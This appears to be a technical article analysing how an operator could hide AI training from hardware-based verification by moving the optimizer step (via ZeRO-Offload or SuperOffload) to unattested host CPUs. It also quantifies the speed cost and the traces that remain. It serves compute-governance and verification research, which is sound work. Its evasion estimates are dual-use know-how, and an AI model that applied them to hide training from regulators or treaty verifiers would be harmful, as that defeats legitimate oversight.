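# Offloading Gradient Computation or Optimizer Steps to Ungoverned Processors

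## How a training step is divided, and what a governed chip can vouch for

Verifying AI training means checking from outside that a data center's operator trains only the models that a law or treaty allows. The main proposals draw their evidence from AI accelerators, the specialized processors (mostly GPUs) that do nearly all the arithmetic of training. A governed chip is an accelerator whose use is monitored or limited under such a rule. But every server also contains an ordinary CPU, and many gaming GPUs and older accelerators are unmonitored. Can an operator use these other processors for the part of training that would reveal a violation, and leave the governed chips with work that looks permitted?

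Part of the gap is deliberate. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a monitoring system for "ML chips", meaning data-center accelerators with fast links between them, such as Google's TPUs or NVIDIA's A100 and H100. He left out consumer GPUs because enforcing training rules there would mean policing people's own computers. He also conceded that hundreds of thousands of ML chips had already been sold, many without the security features his system needs, and that governments might be unable to retrofit or even find them. All this unmonitored hardware sets a lower limit on the size of run the system can reliably detect. That limit concerns runs that use only ungoverned chips. An operator could instead split each step between governed and ungoverned processors, and how much the operator gains by doing so depends on what a step consists of.

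### The training step

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, arranged in a stack of layers. Training adjusts the weights by repeating one step with new text each time, often for millions of steps. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The step begins with the forward pass. The GPU represents each token as a list of numbers, multiplies that list by the weights of the first layer, passes the result to the second, and so on until the last layer outputs a guess at the next token. Inference, the ordinary use of a finished model, involves only this pass. In training, the software also compares the guess with the token that really came next to calculate an error, and it keeps the layers' intermediate results (the activations) because the next part of the step needs them.

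The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. The result, one number per weight, is the gradient.

A large training run splits the text across many GPUs, and each group of GPUs computes a gradient from its own share. The GPUs then average these gradients over the links between them before updating the weights. Without the averaging, the groups' copies of the model would diverge.

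The optimizer step comes last and uses the averaged gradient to compute new weights. The weights do not change until then, so a machine that ran forward and backward passes for a month but discarded the gradients would not have trained the model.

### What each part costs

Engineers count training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A dense model uses all its $N$ weights for every token. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass takes $2N$ FLOP per token.

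The backward pass takes twice as much, for a reason that a single layer shows. Write the layer as $y = Wx$, with input $x$, weights $W$ and output $y$. The forward pass needs this one product. The backward pass starts from $\delta$, the sensitivity of the error to $y$, and needs two products of the same size: $W^{\top}\delta$, which carries the sensitivity down to the layer below, and $\delta x^{\top}$, which is the gradient for $W$ itself. So the backward pass costs $4N$ FLOP per token and the two passes together $6N$. (The count leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, known as attention. For the 70-billion-weight model below, with texts of 8,192 tokens, that would add roughly 8 percent.)

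The optimizer step runs on a different scale. Most large language models use Adam or a close variant of it, which keeps two running averages for every weight: $m$, of the gradient $g$, and $v$, of the gradient's square. At each step it computes

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}.$$

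Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly past gradients fade from the averages, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction for the first steps, needed because both averages start at zero. A weight moves by nearly the full learning rate each step if its gradient keeps the same sign, but hardly moves if the sign keeps flipping.

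That is about fifteen operations per weight per step, however many tokens the step contains. The two passes take six operations per weight for every token, so in a step with 4 million tokens they take 24 million operations per weight.

Memory divides quite differently. GPUs multiply 16-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones, so the passes use 16 bits, or 2 bytes, for each weight. The optimizer cannot work at that precision. In the common 16-bit format for training, an update smaller than about one part in 500 of a weight disappears in rounding, and many updates are smaller than that. Mixed-precision training therefore keeps a second, 32-bit copy of every weight for the optimizer alone. The usual budget is:

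- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 12 bytes of optimizer state, made up of the 32-bit weight, $m$ and $v$ at 4 bytes each

This gives 16 bytes per weight, the conventional figure behind most published calculations, though some systems store the gradient in 32 bits and others compress the averages to 8 bits. The optimizer step uses three quarters of this memory but accounts for less than a millionth of the arithmetic, which is why it can be moved off the GPU.

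### A run of 70 billion weights

Take a model with 70 billion weights in 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, which is how many numbers represent each token between one layer and the next. Each step uses 4 million tokens. The operator has 1,024 GPUs, each sustaining 400 trillion FLOP a second, about 40 percent of the rated peak of an H100. Call this the reference run. One step costs

$$6 \times (70\times10^{9}) \times (4\times10^{6}) = 1.68\times10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

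The GPUs together deliver about $4.1\times10^{17}$ FLOP per second, so a step takes about 4.1 seconds. The weights, gradients and optimizer state take up 1.12 TB, at 16 bytes per weight.

| Part of the step | Arithmetic (FLOP) | Time on the 1,024 GPUs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | $5.6\times10^{17}$ | 1.4 s | reads 140 GB of weights, leaves activations |
| Backward pass | $1.12\times10^{18}$ | 2.7 s | reads weights and activations, produces 140 GB of gradients |
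| Averaging of gradients | very little | mostly overlaps with the backward pass | sends gradients between GPUs |
| Optimizer step | about $10^{12}$ | under a millisecond | reads and rewrites 840 GB of optimizer state |

The time for the optimizer step assumes that the operator divides the optimizer state evenly over all the GPUs. It depends on their memory bandwidth, since the arithmetic would take only microseconds. All the times in the table would be somewhat longer in a real run, because GPUs wait for one another and sometimes fail.

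### The server, and where proof stops

A typical training server has eight accelerators, so the reference run fills 128 servers. Each accelerator has its own high-bandwidth memory. An H100 has 80 GB, which it can read at more than 3 TB a second. The server's host is one or two ordinary CPUs with a larger and slower memory, often 1 or 2 TB. The host runs the operating system, loads the text and launches the accelerators' calculations.

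Data moves between the CPU and GPU over the host link. In most servers this link is PCIe, whose fifth generation carries about 64 GB a second each way. NVIDIA's modules that combine a CPU and a GPU use a faster link, NVLink-C2C, which carries up to 450 GB a second each way. Other links connect the GPUs within a server, and a network connects them to the rest of the cluster, often at 50 GB a second per GPU.

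Data of this size fits easily in host memory. A single server with 2 TB of host memory could hold the reference run's entire model state, and if the operator spreads the optimizer state over all 128 servers, each has to store less than 7 GB of it.

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which firmware or software it is running and in what state. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. The attested boundary is the set of processors, memory and links whose state the hardware can prove this way. If the boundary encloses only the accelerator, it includes the accelerator's cores, high-bandwidth memory, firmware and its own ends of the links. It excludes the host CPU, host memory, operating system, network cards and anything at the far end of the network.

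If the operator moves the optimizer step to the host, 140 GB of gradients leave the accelerators over the host links in every step of the reference run, and 140 GB of new 16-bit weights come back. Firmware inside the boundary could record both transfers, but it could not establish that a CPU ran Adam in between. Inference-only servers also load weights when the operator swaps models, though much less often than every four seconds. As long as the forward and backward passes stay on the accelerator, their arithmetic happens inside the boundary, where firmware could in principle log it or the weights it uses.

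NVIDIA already offers attestation of roughly this extent through Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners of its data-center GPUs. NVIDIA's post introducing the service describes a check that runs daily or on demand. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware and configuration with a certificate held on the device, and an NVIDIA server compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. As described, the check does not show whether the GPU was training a model or serving one. The attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, while owners of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, get only the monitoring.

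Fleet Intelligence also gathers telemetry from the host, the GPUs, the links between them and the network, which might seem to push the boundary outward. But a program on the host collects these readings, and the operator installs that program like any other Linux package. The signatures that NVIDIA describes cover the GPU's measurements. Against an operator who controls the host and means to deceive, unsigned readings from that same host are weak evidence. (This is no defect in the product, which NVIDIA built for customers who want to know the health of their own machines.)

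Verification can extend beyond the accelerator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes network cards and switches among the hardware that could carry verification functions. Covering the host CPU and its memory as well would close off the most convenient place to hide an optimizer step.

### Two rules an operator might want to break

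Shavit's list of what rules on training could cover includes the total compute of a run, the content of its data, the fraction of steps that use reinforcement learning, the finished model's scores on agreed tests, and combinations of these. Offloading most directly affects two kinds of rule.

One kind of rule bans training but allows inference. For example, a treaty might let data centers serve existing models to users but forbid them to train new ones. The other kind caps training compute or requires reports of any run above a threshold. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, as O'Gara and colleagues note. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On 15 trillion tokens, the reference run would take 3.75 million steps, about 178 days and $6.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, about a sixteenth of the order's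 threshold.

Of the two, the ban is much more exposed to offloading. To enforce it, a verifier has to distinguish training from other work, and the signs of training are the backward pass and its stored activations, the averaging of gradients, the weights that change every few seconds, and the 840 GB of optimizer state. Moving the optimizer step to other processors takes the optimizer state and the weight update off the governed chips, and adds almost nothing to the arithmetic those processors must do. If the operator also manages to move the backward pass, the governed chips run only a forward pass, which the rule permits.

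A cap limits the amount of computation, so offloading a small part of the work does almost nothing to evade it. Moving the optimizer step off the governed chips lowers their FLOP count by less than one part in a million. Moving the whole backward pass lowers it to a third, so a run of $3\times10^{26}$ FLOP would appear as $10^{26}$. Ungoverned processors would then have to perform the other $2\times10^{26}$ FLOP, and for the reference run to keep its pace, they would have to do the work of about 683 of the 1,024 GPUs. An operator with that much hidden hardware already has most of what it would need to run the whole job there.

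A cap on training compute, however, normally excludes inference, so the verifier still has to decide which FLOP count as training. If a developer can record forward passes on governed chips as inference, the count for the run falls to zero rather than to a third. Such a cap therefore has the same weakness as the ban. A limit on all computation by governed chips, whatever its purpose, would avoid this weakness, but it would also restrict companies that only serve models to customers.

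How far an operator would go to break a rule depends on what kind of cheat it is. Shavit names two parties, the Prover, which develops the AI system and has to show compliance, and the Verifier, which checks. He treats the Prover as a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Such a Prover would not switch off the logging or turn inspectors away, since either would give it away.

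The assumption also changes what counts as successful offloading. A Prover with enough at stake may accept that slower processors make a run take two or three times as long. But it cannot leave evidence that it has no innocent explanation for, such as gradient-sized transfers over the host link every few seconds, or a purchase of several hundred GPUs missing from its declared inventory. Offloading part of a step therefore has to be fast enough and also look innocent to the Verifier, which depends on what the Verifier can inspect.

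Shavit considers two settings. In the first, a government oversees companies on its own territory and can demand records and punish violations. In the second, states check one another, as the United States and Russia did with missile inspections under the START treaties. The second is harder because a state hacking agency may be helping the Prover, and Shavit wants the system to work even then.

### The law in late 2026

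Hardware that proves what it computes remains a proposal. Drawing on an August 2024 workshop, O'Gara and colleagues group the ideas into four types: verifiable reports on training and inference, checks on which accelerators are connected to one another, checks on location, and chips that operate only under a current license. They write that all four still need robust protection against tampering. The American measures of late 2026 deal instead with where chips are and who uses them.

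The newest of these in force is an export rule on remote access to chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced it as a way to stop buyers from evading shipment limits by using data centers in third countries. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", within one data center or several linked ones, for customers tied to China or other listed countries. A chip's total is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 comes to about 15,800, so the threshold is near 760 such chips, fewer than the reference run uses. The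 rule also requires a license where remote access is used to train models for those customers. This requirement relies on what suppliers know and on the questions they must ask about a data center's clients, with no evidence from the chips.

Congress is close to having the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act, which contains the requirement, cleared committee in March (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to put the act into the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March text, which requires a mechanism to show whether a chip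 has gone to a forbidden destination and allows periodic on-site audits as one way to do so. Rehman, who claims no legal training, objects that audits at predictable intervals would give an operator time to move things out of sight. Neither location tracking nor inventory monitoring would reveal what a chip in its proper place was computing.

Without waiting for the bill, NVIDIA said on 30 November that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, so that BIS can audit the identity and location of their chips. The service then covered just over 100,000 data-center GPUs.

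## ZeRO-Offload: moving the weight update to the host CPU

Engineers moved the optimizer step to the CPU because GPUs were scarce. *ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) presented a system from Microsoft and the University of California, Merced, that trained a model of 13 billion weights on a single GPU with 32 GB of memory. PyTorch, the most common training software, ran out of memory on that GPU with models above 1.4 billion weights. The team released its code in DeepSpeed, an open-source training library. Both DeepSpeed and PyTorch's own tool for large models now support offloading, according to *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025). An operator that wants to move the weight update off its governed chips can therefore turn on an existing, documented feature that has a legitimate purpose.

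Ren and colleagues also worked out which parts of a training step can be moved off the GPU with little slowdown. Their argument holds regardless of the reason for moving them.

### ZeRO and the problem of memory

ZeRO-Offload is named after an earlier Microsoft system, the Zero Redundancy Optimizer. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) addresses wasted memory in ordinary data-parallel training, where every GPU works on different text but keeps its own full set of weights, gradients and optimizer state. At 16 bytes per weight, a model with 1.5 billion weights needs 24 GB, and 64 GPUs would hold 64 identical copies.

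ZeRO instead makes each GPU responsible for one slice of the weights, and it does this in three stages:

- In the first stage, each GPU keeps the optimizer state for its own slice only. It updates that slice and sends the new 16-bit weights to the other GPUs.
- The second stage divides the gradients as well, so a GPU receives the averaged gradient for its slice and discards the rest.
- The third stage also divides the 16-bit weights, and the GPUs have to fetch each layer from one another shortly before they use it.

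A model of 7.5 billion weights on 64 GPUs needs 120 GB of memory per GPU without ZeRO, 31.4 GB with the first stage, 16.6 GB with the second, and 1.9 GB with the third. The first two stages add no traffic between GPUs, while the third increases it by about 50%.

A lab with one GPU cannot divide the state among several. It could move the excess to host memory, but the 2019 paper argued against this because transfers between GPU and CPU could take up to half the training time. Two years later, three of its four authors helped to write *ZeRO-Offload*, which made offloading attractive by moving the weight update to the CPU along with the optimizer state. The competing system L2L kept the optimizer state in host memory but updated the weights on the GPU, so the state had to travel to the GPU and back. Ren and colleagues calculated that L2L moved 28 bytes per weight in every step. If the CPU does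 the update, the optimizer state stays in host memory and only 4 bytes per weight have to move.

### Why 4 bytes, and why only one best division

The derivation represents a training step as a graph. Some nodes are stored data (the 16-bit weights, the 16-bit gradient and the optimizer state), and others are calculations, such as the backward pass or the update. Arrows show data flowing between nodes, and each arrow's label gives the number of bytes that flow in one step. Offloading divides the nodes between the GPU and the CPU. The traffic on the host link is the sum of the labels on the arrows that cross between the two.

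There are many ways to divide the work between the GPU and the CPU. Ren and colleagues narrow them down by requiring, in this order, little arithmetic on the CPU, the least possible traffic between the two processors, and the largest saving of GPU memory.

ZeRO-Offload keeps the forward and backward passes on the GPU because CPUs are far too slow for them. For a model with $M$ weights and a step of $B$ tokens, the two passes take $6MB$ FLOP. This is $O(MB)$, so the work doubles if either the model or the amount of text doubles. In the type of server that the ZeRO-Offload team used for its tests, the CPU side could do about 2 trillion FLOP a second and each GPU 125 trillion, according to Lian and colleagues. The update can move to the CPU because its work is only $O(M)$, which does not depend on the amount of text.

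The Adam routine that the paper prints takes about 13 operations per weight. As a share of the arithmetic in the two passes, that is

$$\frac{13M}{6MB}=\frac{13}{6B}.$$

The size of the model cancels out, so the share depends only on the number of tokens per step. For the reference run, it is about one part in 1.8 million. Real optimizers do some extra work, such as scaling down gradients that are too large, but even at 50 operations per weight the share would be only two parts in a million.

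The amount of data sent between the GPU and CPU determines most of the remaining choices about where to run each part of training. The forward and backward passes use the 16-bit weights to compute the gradient, and the update uses the gradient to produce new 16-bit weights for the next step. Because these operations form a loop, running only some of them on the CPU requires at least two transfers per step, one in each direction. Each transfer carries at least 2 bytes per weight, so at least 4 bytes per weight cross the host link in every step.

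Most lines cost more than this. The GPU reads the 16-bit weights in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, so separating the weights from the passes would put 4 bytes on that arrow alone and at least 6 in total. Separating any part of the 32-bit optimizer state from the update costs at least 6 bytes too. To stay at the minimum, the 16-bit weights must remain on the GPU with the passes, and the entire optimizer state must go wherever the update goes. This leaves only the location of the gradient and the location of the update to choose:

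| Gradient stored on | Update and optimizer state on | GPU memory per weight | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | GPU | 16 bytes | none |
| CPU | GPU | 14 bytes | 1.14 times |
| GPU | CPU | 4 bytes | 4 times |
| CPU | CPU | 2 bytes | 8 times |

The first row is ordinary training without offloading. The other three all move 4 bytes per weight, so the last row wins on memory. (The published table prints 4 bytes in that row as well. This must be a misprint, since only the 2-byte weights remain on the GPU and the saving printed beside it is eightfold.)

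Ren and colleagues call this division "unique optimal", which is correct under their assumptions. One assumption is that each component is either offloaded entirely or kept entirely on the GPU. They acknowledge in a footnote that leaving part of the optimizer state on the GPU would reduce the traffic. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Elixir*, recommend doing so when GPU memory is free, because it spares the CPU some slow work. This would speed up training, but it would also leave optimizer state on the governed chip, a drawback for an operator with something to hide. Another assumption is the 16-bit format. Rounding gradients to fewer bits would also bring the traffic below 4 bytes, though it might reduce the quality of training.

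Real systems can also send more than the minimum. Huang and colleagues calculate that the traffic doubles to 8 bytes per weight if the 16-bit weights are also kept in host memory and the GPU fetches them for each pass. Lian and colleagues found that on NVIDIA's combined CPU-GPU modules, which have a very fast internal link, sending 32-bit numbers is usually faster than having the CPU convert them. Dividing the work so that only 4 bytes per weight are sent is best where the link is the bottleneck, as it was in 2021.

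### One step from start to finish

On a single GPU, the 16-bit weights are already in GPU memory when a step begins, so the forward pass requires no data from the host's optimizer. The backward pass then computes gradients one layer at a time, starting with the last. The GPU sends each layer's gradient to host memory as soon as it is computed, then frees the space. Much of the transfer therefore overlaps with the backward pass, and the GPU never holds more than a small part of the gradient.

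When all the gradients have arrived, the CPU runs Adam on them and on the optimizer state, which stays in host memory. It rounds the new weights to 16 bits and copies them to the GPU in pieces, sending one piece while it calculates the next. The next forward pass can start once the last piece arrives.

This schedule leaves the GPU idle while it waits for the CPU. Lian and colleagues explain that the CPU cannot start updating weights as soon as the first gradients arrive, because training software normally checks the size of the whole gradient first and shrinks it if it is too large. On current hardware the idle time can take up a large part of the step, though newer schedules avoid most of it.

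With several GPUs, ZeRO-Offload uses the second stage of ZeRO. The GPUs first average their gradients over the links between them, which they would use anyway. Each GPU then sends the host only the averaged gradients for its own slice of the weights, receives the updated slice and passes it on to the other GPUs. Total data traffic over the host links stays at 4 bytes per weight however many GPUs there are, and each additional server adds another CPU to share the work. In the reference run, each of the 1,024 GPUs would handle about 68 million weights, sending 137 MB of gradients and receiving 137 MB of weights per step.

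ZeRO-Offload alone could not handle the reference run, because it requires every GPU to hold a full copy of the 16-bit weights. That copy is 140 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory. The operator would also have to use model parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices across several GPUs. ZeRO-Offload supports this, and the optimizer step can still move to the host CPU in the same way.

### Keeping the CPU from slowing the run

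PyTorch's own Adam routine for CPUs took 14.76 seconds to update 10 billion weights on Ren and colleagues' test server, so they wrote a faster one, CPU-Adam, which took 2.57 seconds. CPU-Adam processes many weights with one instruction, spreads the work over all the processor's cores and arranges its loops so that the cores spend less time waiting for memory. It was about five to six times as fast as PyTorch's routine across the sizes they tested, from 1 to 10 billion weights. A GPU updated 10 billion weights in 1.00 second, so the CPU took only about 2.6 times as long, even though the GPU is 60 times as fast in raw arithmetic.

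The gap is so small because the update's speed depends mainly on memory speed. To update 10 billion weights, the CPU must read and rewrite 12 bytes of optimizer state for each, which moves 240 GB in all. It did this in 2.57 seconds, or about 93 GB a second, close to the 100 GB a second that Lian and colleagues list for the CPU memory of such a server. The arithmetic alone would have taken the same CPU less than a tenth of a second. An ungoverned processor for this job therefore needs plenty of fast memory but very little computing power, and ordinary servers already have enough of both.

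ZeRO-Offload offers a one-step delay for cases where waiting for the CPU still slows training. Normally the gradient from step 10 changes the weights before step 11 begins. With the delay, the GPU starts step 11 immediately on the old weights while the CPU works on the gradient from step 10, and the GPU uses the resulting weights in step 12. The GPU then hardly has to wait, but it always trains on weights one update out of date.

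The delay changes the mathematics of training, so Ren and colleagues checked whether it harms the model. They trained a GPT-2 model for 100,000 steps, turning on the delay after the first 40 because gradients change quickly at the start. The error fell slightly more slowly at first than in the ordinary run, but matched it after about 5,000 steps. They also fine-tuned BERT-large, a model of 336 million weights, to answer questions about a text. Its final score was 92.8 with or without the delay. At a small batch size of 8 per GPU, the delay raised training speed by 12 to 59 percent, depending on the model's size.

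The delay would hardly affect the speed of the reference run. Each server's CPU would have about 550 million weights to update, which at the speed measured in 2021 takes roughly an eighth of a second in a 4.1-second step. But the delay would give the CPU most of the following step to finish. With several seconds available, a much slower processor, or one in another building, could do the update. The experiments support this only for a delay of one step and used models far smaller than 70 billion weights, so they do not show how a longer delay would affect a run of that size.

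### What the tests measured

The team ran most of its tests on an NVIDIA DGX-2, a server with 16 V100 GPUs of 32 GB each, two Intel Xeon processors and 1.5 TB of host memory. The largest model sizes that fit are consistent with the memory each weight needs. At 16 bytes per weight, PyTorch's maximum of 1.4 billion weights takes up 22 GB, which leaves some room for activations. With only the 16-bit weights on the GPU, 13 billion weights take up 26 GB.

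On one V100, ZeRO-Offload trained a model with 10 billion weights at 40 trillion FLOP a second (40 TFLOPS), while PyTorch reached 30 TFLOPS on the largest model it could train, which had 1.4 billion. Because the models differ, this comparison doesn't show that offloading itself makes training faster. Ren and colleagues also tested both systems on the same model, with 1 billion weights. At batch sizes small enough for PyTorch to fit everything on the GPU, PyTorch was 8 percent faster on average, mainly because it had no data to move over the host link. But offloading frees memory for larger batches, which use the GPU more efficiently. When each system ran at its best batch size, ZeRO-Offload was 39 percent faster.

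L2L moved seven times as much data over the link as ZeRO-Offload, which moved no more than necessary, yet ZeRO-Offload was only 14 percent faster on average. Transfers therefore did not dominate L2L's training step, even on the slow links of 2021.

With ZeRO-Offload and model parallelism, a single DGX-2 could train a model of 70 billion weights, the same size as the reference run's, at more than 30 TFLOPS per GPU. Megatron, NVIDIA's software for splitting models over GPUs, ran out of memory above 15 billion weights on the same machine. The offloaded run would have kept about 980 GB of gradients and optimizer state in the server's host memory. One such server would still be too slow to complete the reference run in a useful time. Its sixteen GPUs, at 30 TFLOPS each, would need about an hour for each step of 4 million tokens, or some 400 years for all 15 trillion.

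The last test matters most for large operators. Ren and colleagues trained a model of 10 billion weights on up to eight DGX-2 servers (128 GPUs) and found that total speed grew almost in proportion to the number of GPUs. They also ran the model with ZeRO's second stage alone, which keeps everything on the GPUs. This setup ran out of memory on 16 GPUs or fewer and was slightly slower than ZeRO-Offload on 32. It was faster on 64 and 128, because each GPU then had room for its slice and no time was spent moving data to and from the host.

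Memory is not a constraint for the reference run, which uses 1,024 GPUs. If the operator spreads the model state evenly, it takes up only 1.1 GB of each GPU's 80 GB, and offloading would free less than 1 GB. An honest operator of that size therefore has little reason to offload the optimizer, but a small lab fine-tuning a large model on one server has a very good reason to do so. A verifier should therefore consider how many GPUs a run uses before treating offloading as suspicious.

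### Muon, an optimizer that fits the CPU badly

Ren and colleagues designed their division of work between GPU and CPU for Adam, which updates each weight independently. Muon, which has begun to replace Adam in large language models (Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used it), works on whole matrices. It takes the running average of a matrix's gradient and reshapes it so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. *DMuon* (2026) explains that this reshaping, called the Newton–Schulz iteration, consists mainly of large matrix multiplications, and that the computation they require grows quickly with matrix size.

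For a square matrix of side $m$, each round of the iteration takes three multiplications of $2m^3$ FLOP each, or $6m$ FLOP per weight. Muon normally uses five rounds. At the reference run's hidden size of 8,192, this comes to about 246,000 FLOP per weight, compared with 13 for Adam. This raises the work of the weight update from $O(M)$ to $O(Mm)$.

The iteration still adds little work on the GPUs. A personal blog post, *muon optimizer newton schulz orthogonalized momentum*, puts the upper limit at $Tm/B$ of the training arithmetic, where $T$ is the number of rounds, or about 1 percent for the reference run. Measured times tend to be higher because batches are often smaller and the multiplications less efficient. In *Spectral Allocation* (2026), the iteration took 8.8 percent of each step in a test with a 1-billion-weight model, and *Turbo-Muon* (2025) gives 10 to 20 percent as typical.

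The same work would be far too slow on the host CPUs, because it takes up to $1.7\times10^{16}$ FLOP per step. If each of the 128 servers had a CPU capable of 3 trillion FLOP a second, which is Lian and colleagues' figure for NVIDIA's Grace, the update would take about 45 seconds, eleven times as long as the entire step takes now. ZeRO's slicing is also a problem, because running the iteration on separate pieces of a matrix gives a different answer from running it on the whole, as *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) points out. The hosts would first have to exchange data and reassemble the matrices.

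An operator could leave the Newton–Schulz iteration on the GPU and offload only the stored state, but part of the update would still run on the governed chip. The operator could instead go back to Adam. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* cites earlier work in which Muon matched AdamW, the common variant of Adam, with about half the training FLOP. If that holds for large runs, an operator that gives up Muon to hide the update could need up to twice the computation for the same model.

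### What remains on the governed chip

With Adam and the division between GPU and CPU that Ren and colleagues recommend, the update code and all 840 GB of the reference run's optimizer state move from the GPUs to the host. The 140 GB of stored gradients move too, although each gradient still exists briefly on the GPU that computes it. In total, seven eighths of the model state moves to memory that an attestation of the accelerator does not cover.

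The remaining eighth is the 16-bit weights, which an inference server would also hold, so a verifier who looked only for optimizer state in GPU memory would miss the training run. But the other signs of training all stay on the GPUs: the backward pass and its activations, the averaging of gradients, and a complete new set of weights every four seconds.

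## Offloading in current training systems and its cost in speed

If an operator moves the weight update to the host, the GPUs have to wait for the new weights. This wait can take up half of every step on a single GPU with a small batch, but takes up about 1 percent on a cluster like the reference run's.

### SuperOffload on Grace Hopper

Lian and colleagues built SuperOffload for NVIDIA's GH200, a module that joins a Hopper GPU to a 72-core Grace CPU by NVLink-C2C. This link has about 14 times the bandwidth of the PCIe link in a server with A100 GPUs. Even so, when the team ran ZeRO-Offload on a GH200, the GPU sat idle for 40 to 50 percent of each step, because CPU speed had not increased as much as link bandwidth or GPU speed. A Hopper GPU does 330 times as much arithmetic per second as the Grace CPU, while in the V100 servers of the original ZeRO-Offload tests the ratio was about 60. The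 newer GPU therefore finishes its forward and backward passes sooner and then waits for the CPU.

SuperOffload shortens the wait mainly by starting the updates early. The CPU updates each group of weights as soon as that group's gradient arrives, and the check on the size of the whole gradient runs later, during the next forward pass. If the check fails, the CPU undoes the update and repeats it with a scaled-down gradient, so training stays mathematically the same. Failures are rare once a run has settled. In a test with a 175-billion-weight model on 16 GH200s, the system undid 93 updates between steps 1,000 and 80,000, each taking about two seconds.

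An early start does not help with the gradients that arrive last. The backward pass ends at the first layer, which is also where the next forward pass begins, so the GPU has nothing to do while the CPU updates that layer. SuperOffload therefore keeps the optimizer state for the last few groups of weights on the GPU, if there is room, and updates them there. It also has an Adam routine written for Grace, about three times as fast as PyTorch's. Finally, it sends 32-bit numbers over the fast link, which doubles the traffic to 8 bytes per weight. Lian and colleagues added these changes one at a time while training a 5-billion-weight model:

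| Version of the system | Throughput (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|
| Without the four changes | 116 |
| Adam routine for Grace added | 128 |
| 32-bit transfers added | 144 |
| Early updates added | 209 |
| Last groups kept on the GPU | 239 |

Only the last change leaves optimizer state on the GPU. An operator who wanted none there could omit that change and run at 209 TFLOPS, 12 percent below the full system.

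On a single GH200, SuperOffload was up to 67 percent faster than PyTorch without offloading. Part of the gain comes from moving the optimizer state off the GPU, which frees memory for activations that PyTorch would have to discard and recompute. Recomputation typically lowers throughput by about a third. The largest model that fitted on one GH200 grew from 3.5 billion weights with PyTorch to 15 billion with ZeRO-Offload and 25 billion with SuperOffload. A cluster with spare memory, like the reference run's, would not benefit from the freed memory.

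### The reference run on 128 hosts

Lian and colleagues measured throughput on at most 16 GPUs, so an estimate for 1,024 has to be calculated. Suppose the operator divides the optimizer state evenly among all the GPUs, and each host updates the slices for its own eight. Over fifth-generation PCIe, each GPU then needs about 2 milliseconds to send its 137 MB of gradients and about 2 more to receive its new weights. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives about 26 GB a second as the practical limit of a fourth-generation link, at which each transfer would take about 5 milliseconds. With either link, the transfers take a negligible share of a 4.1-second step.

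The hosts' memory has more to do. For each weight, the CPU reads and rewrites 12 bytes of optimizer state, which makes 24 bytes of traffic. The 2-byte gradient and the new 2-byte weight each enter memory once and leave it once, which adds 8 more. At 32 bytes per weight, a step moves 2.2 TB in all, or 17.5 GB per host. How long this takes depends on the CPU:

| Basis of the estimate | Time per host | Share of a 4.1-second step |
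|---|---|---|
| CPU-Adam as measured on Intel Xeons in 2021 | 141 ms | 3.4% |
| Host memory at 200 GB a second, Yuan and colleagues' figure for an H200 server | 88 ms | 2.1% |
| Adam as Lian and colleagues measured it on one Grace CPU (8 billion weights in 0.608 s) | 42 ms | 1.0% |

Adding both PCIe 5 transfers brings the Grace figure to about 46 milliseconds, or 1.1 percent of a step. This would lengthen the 178-day run by two days, compared with about six days on the 2021 Xeons. These figures assume that nothing overlaps, but in practice most of the gradients cross the link during the backward pass, and early updates would hide much of the CPU's work. The hosts also have to load text and launch the GPUs' calculations, which could slow the update somewhat. The estimate holds only for Adam, since Muon's matrix multiplications would overwhelm the CPUs. Still, losing a few days in six months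 would hardly deter a developer willing to break a ban on training.

The same arithmetic shows why small experiments make offloading look so much more expensive. Let $\tau$ be the CPU's time per weight, $k$ the number of GPUs per host, $F$ the FLOP per second of each GPU and $B$ the number of tokens in a step. With $M$ weights and $G$ GPUs, the update takes $\tau kM/G$ seconds and the two passes take $6MB/(GF)$. Dividing the first by the second gives

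$$\frac{\text{time for the update}}{\text{time for the passes}}=\frac{\tau\,k\,F}{6B}.$$

Model size and the number of GPUs both cancel out. For the reference run, with $\tau = 7.6\times10^{-11}$ seconds (the Grace measurement), the ratio is 0.01. It would rise to 0.03 if the operator switched to GPUs that were three times as fast and kept the same CPUs.

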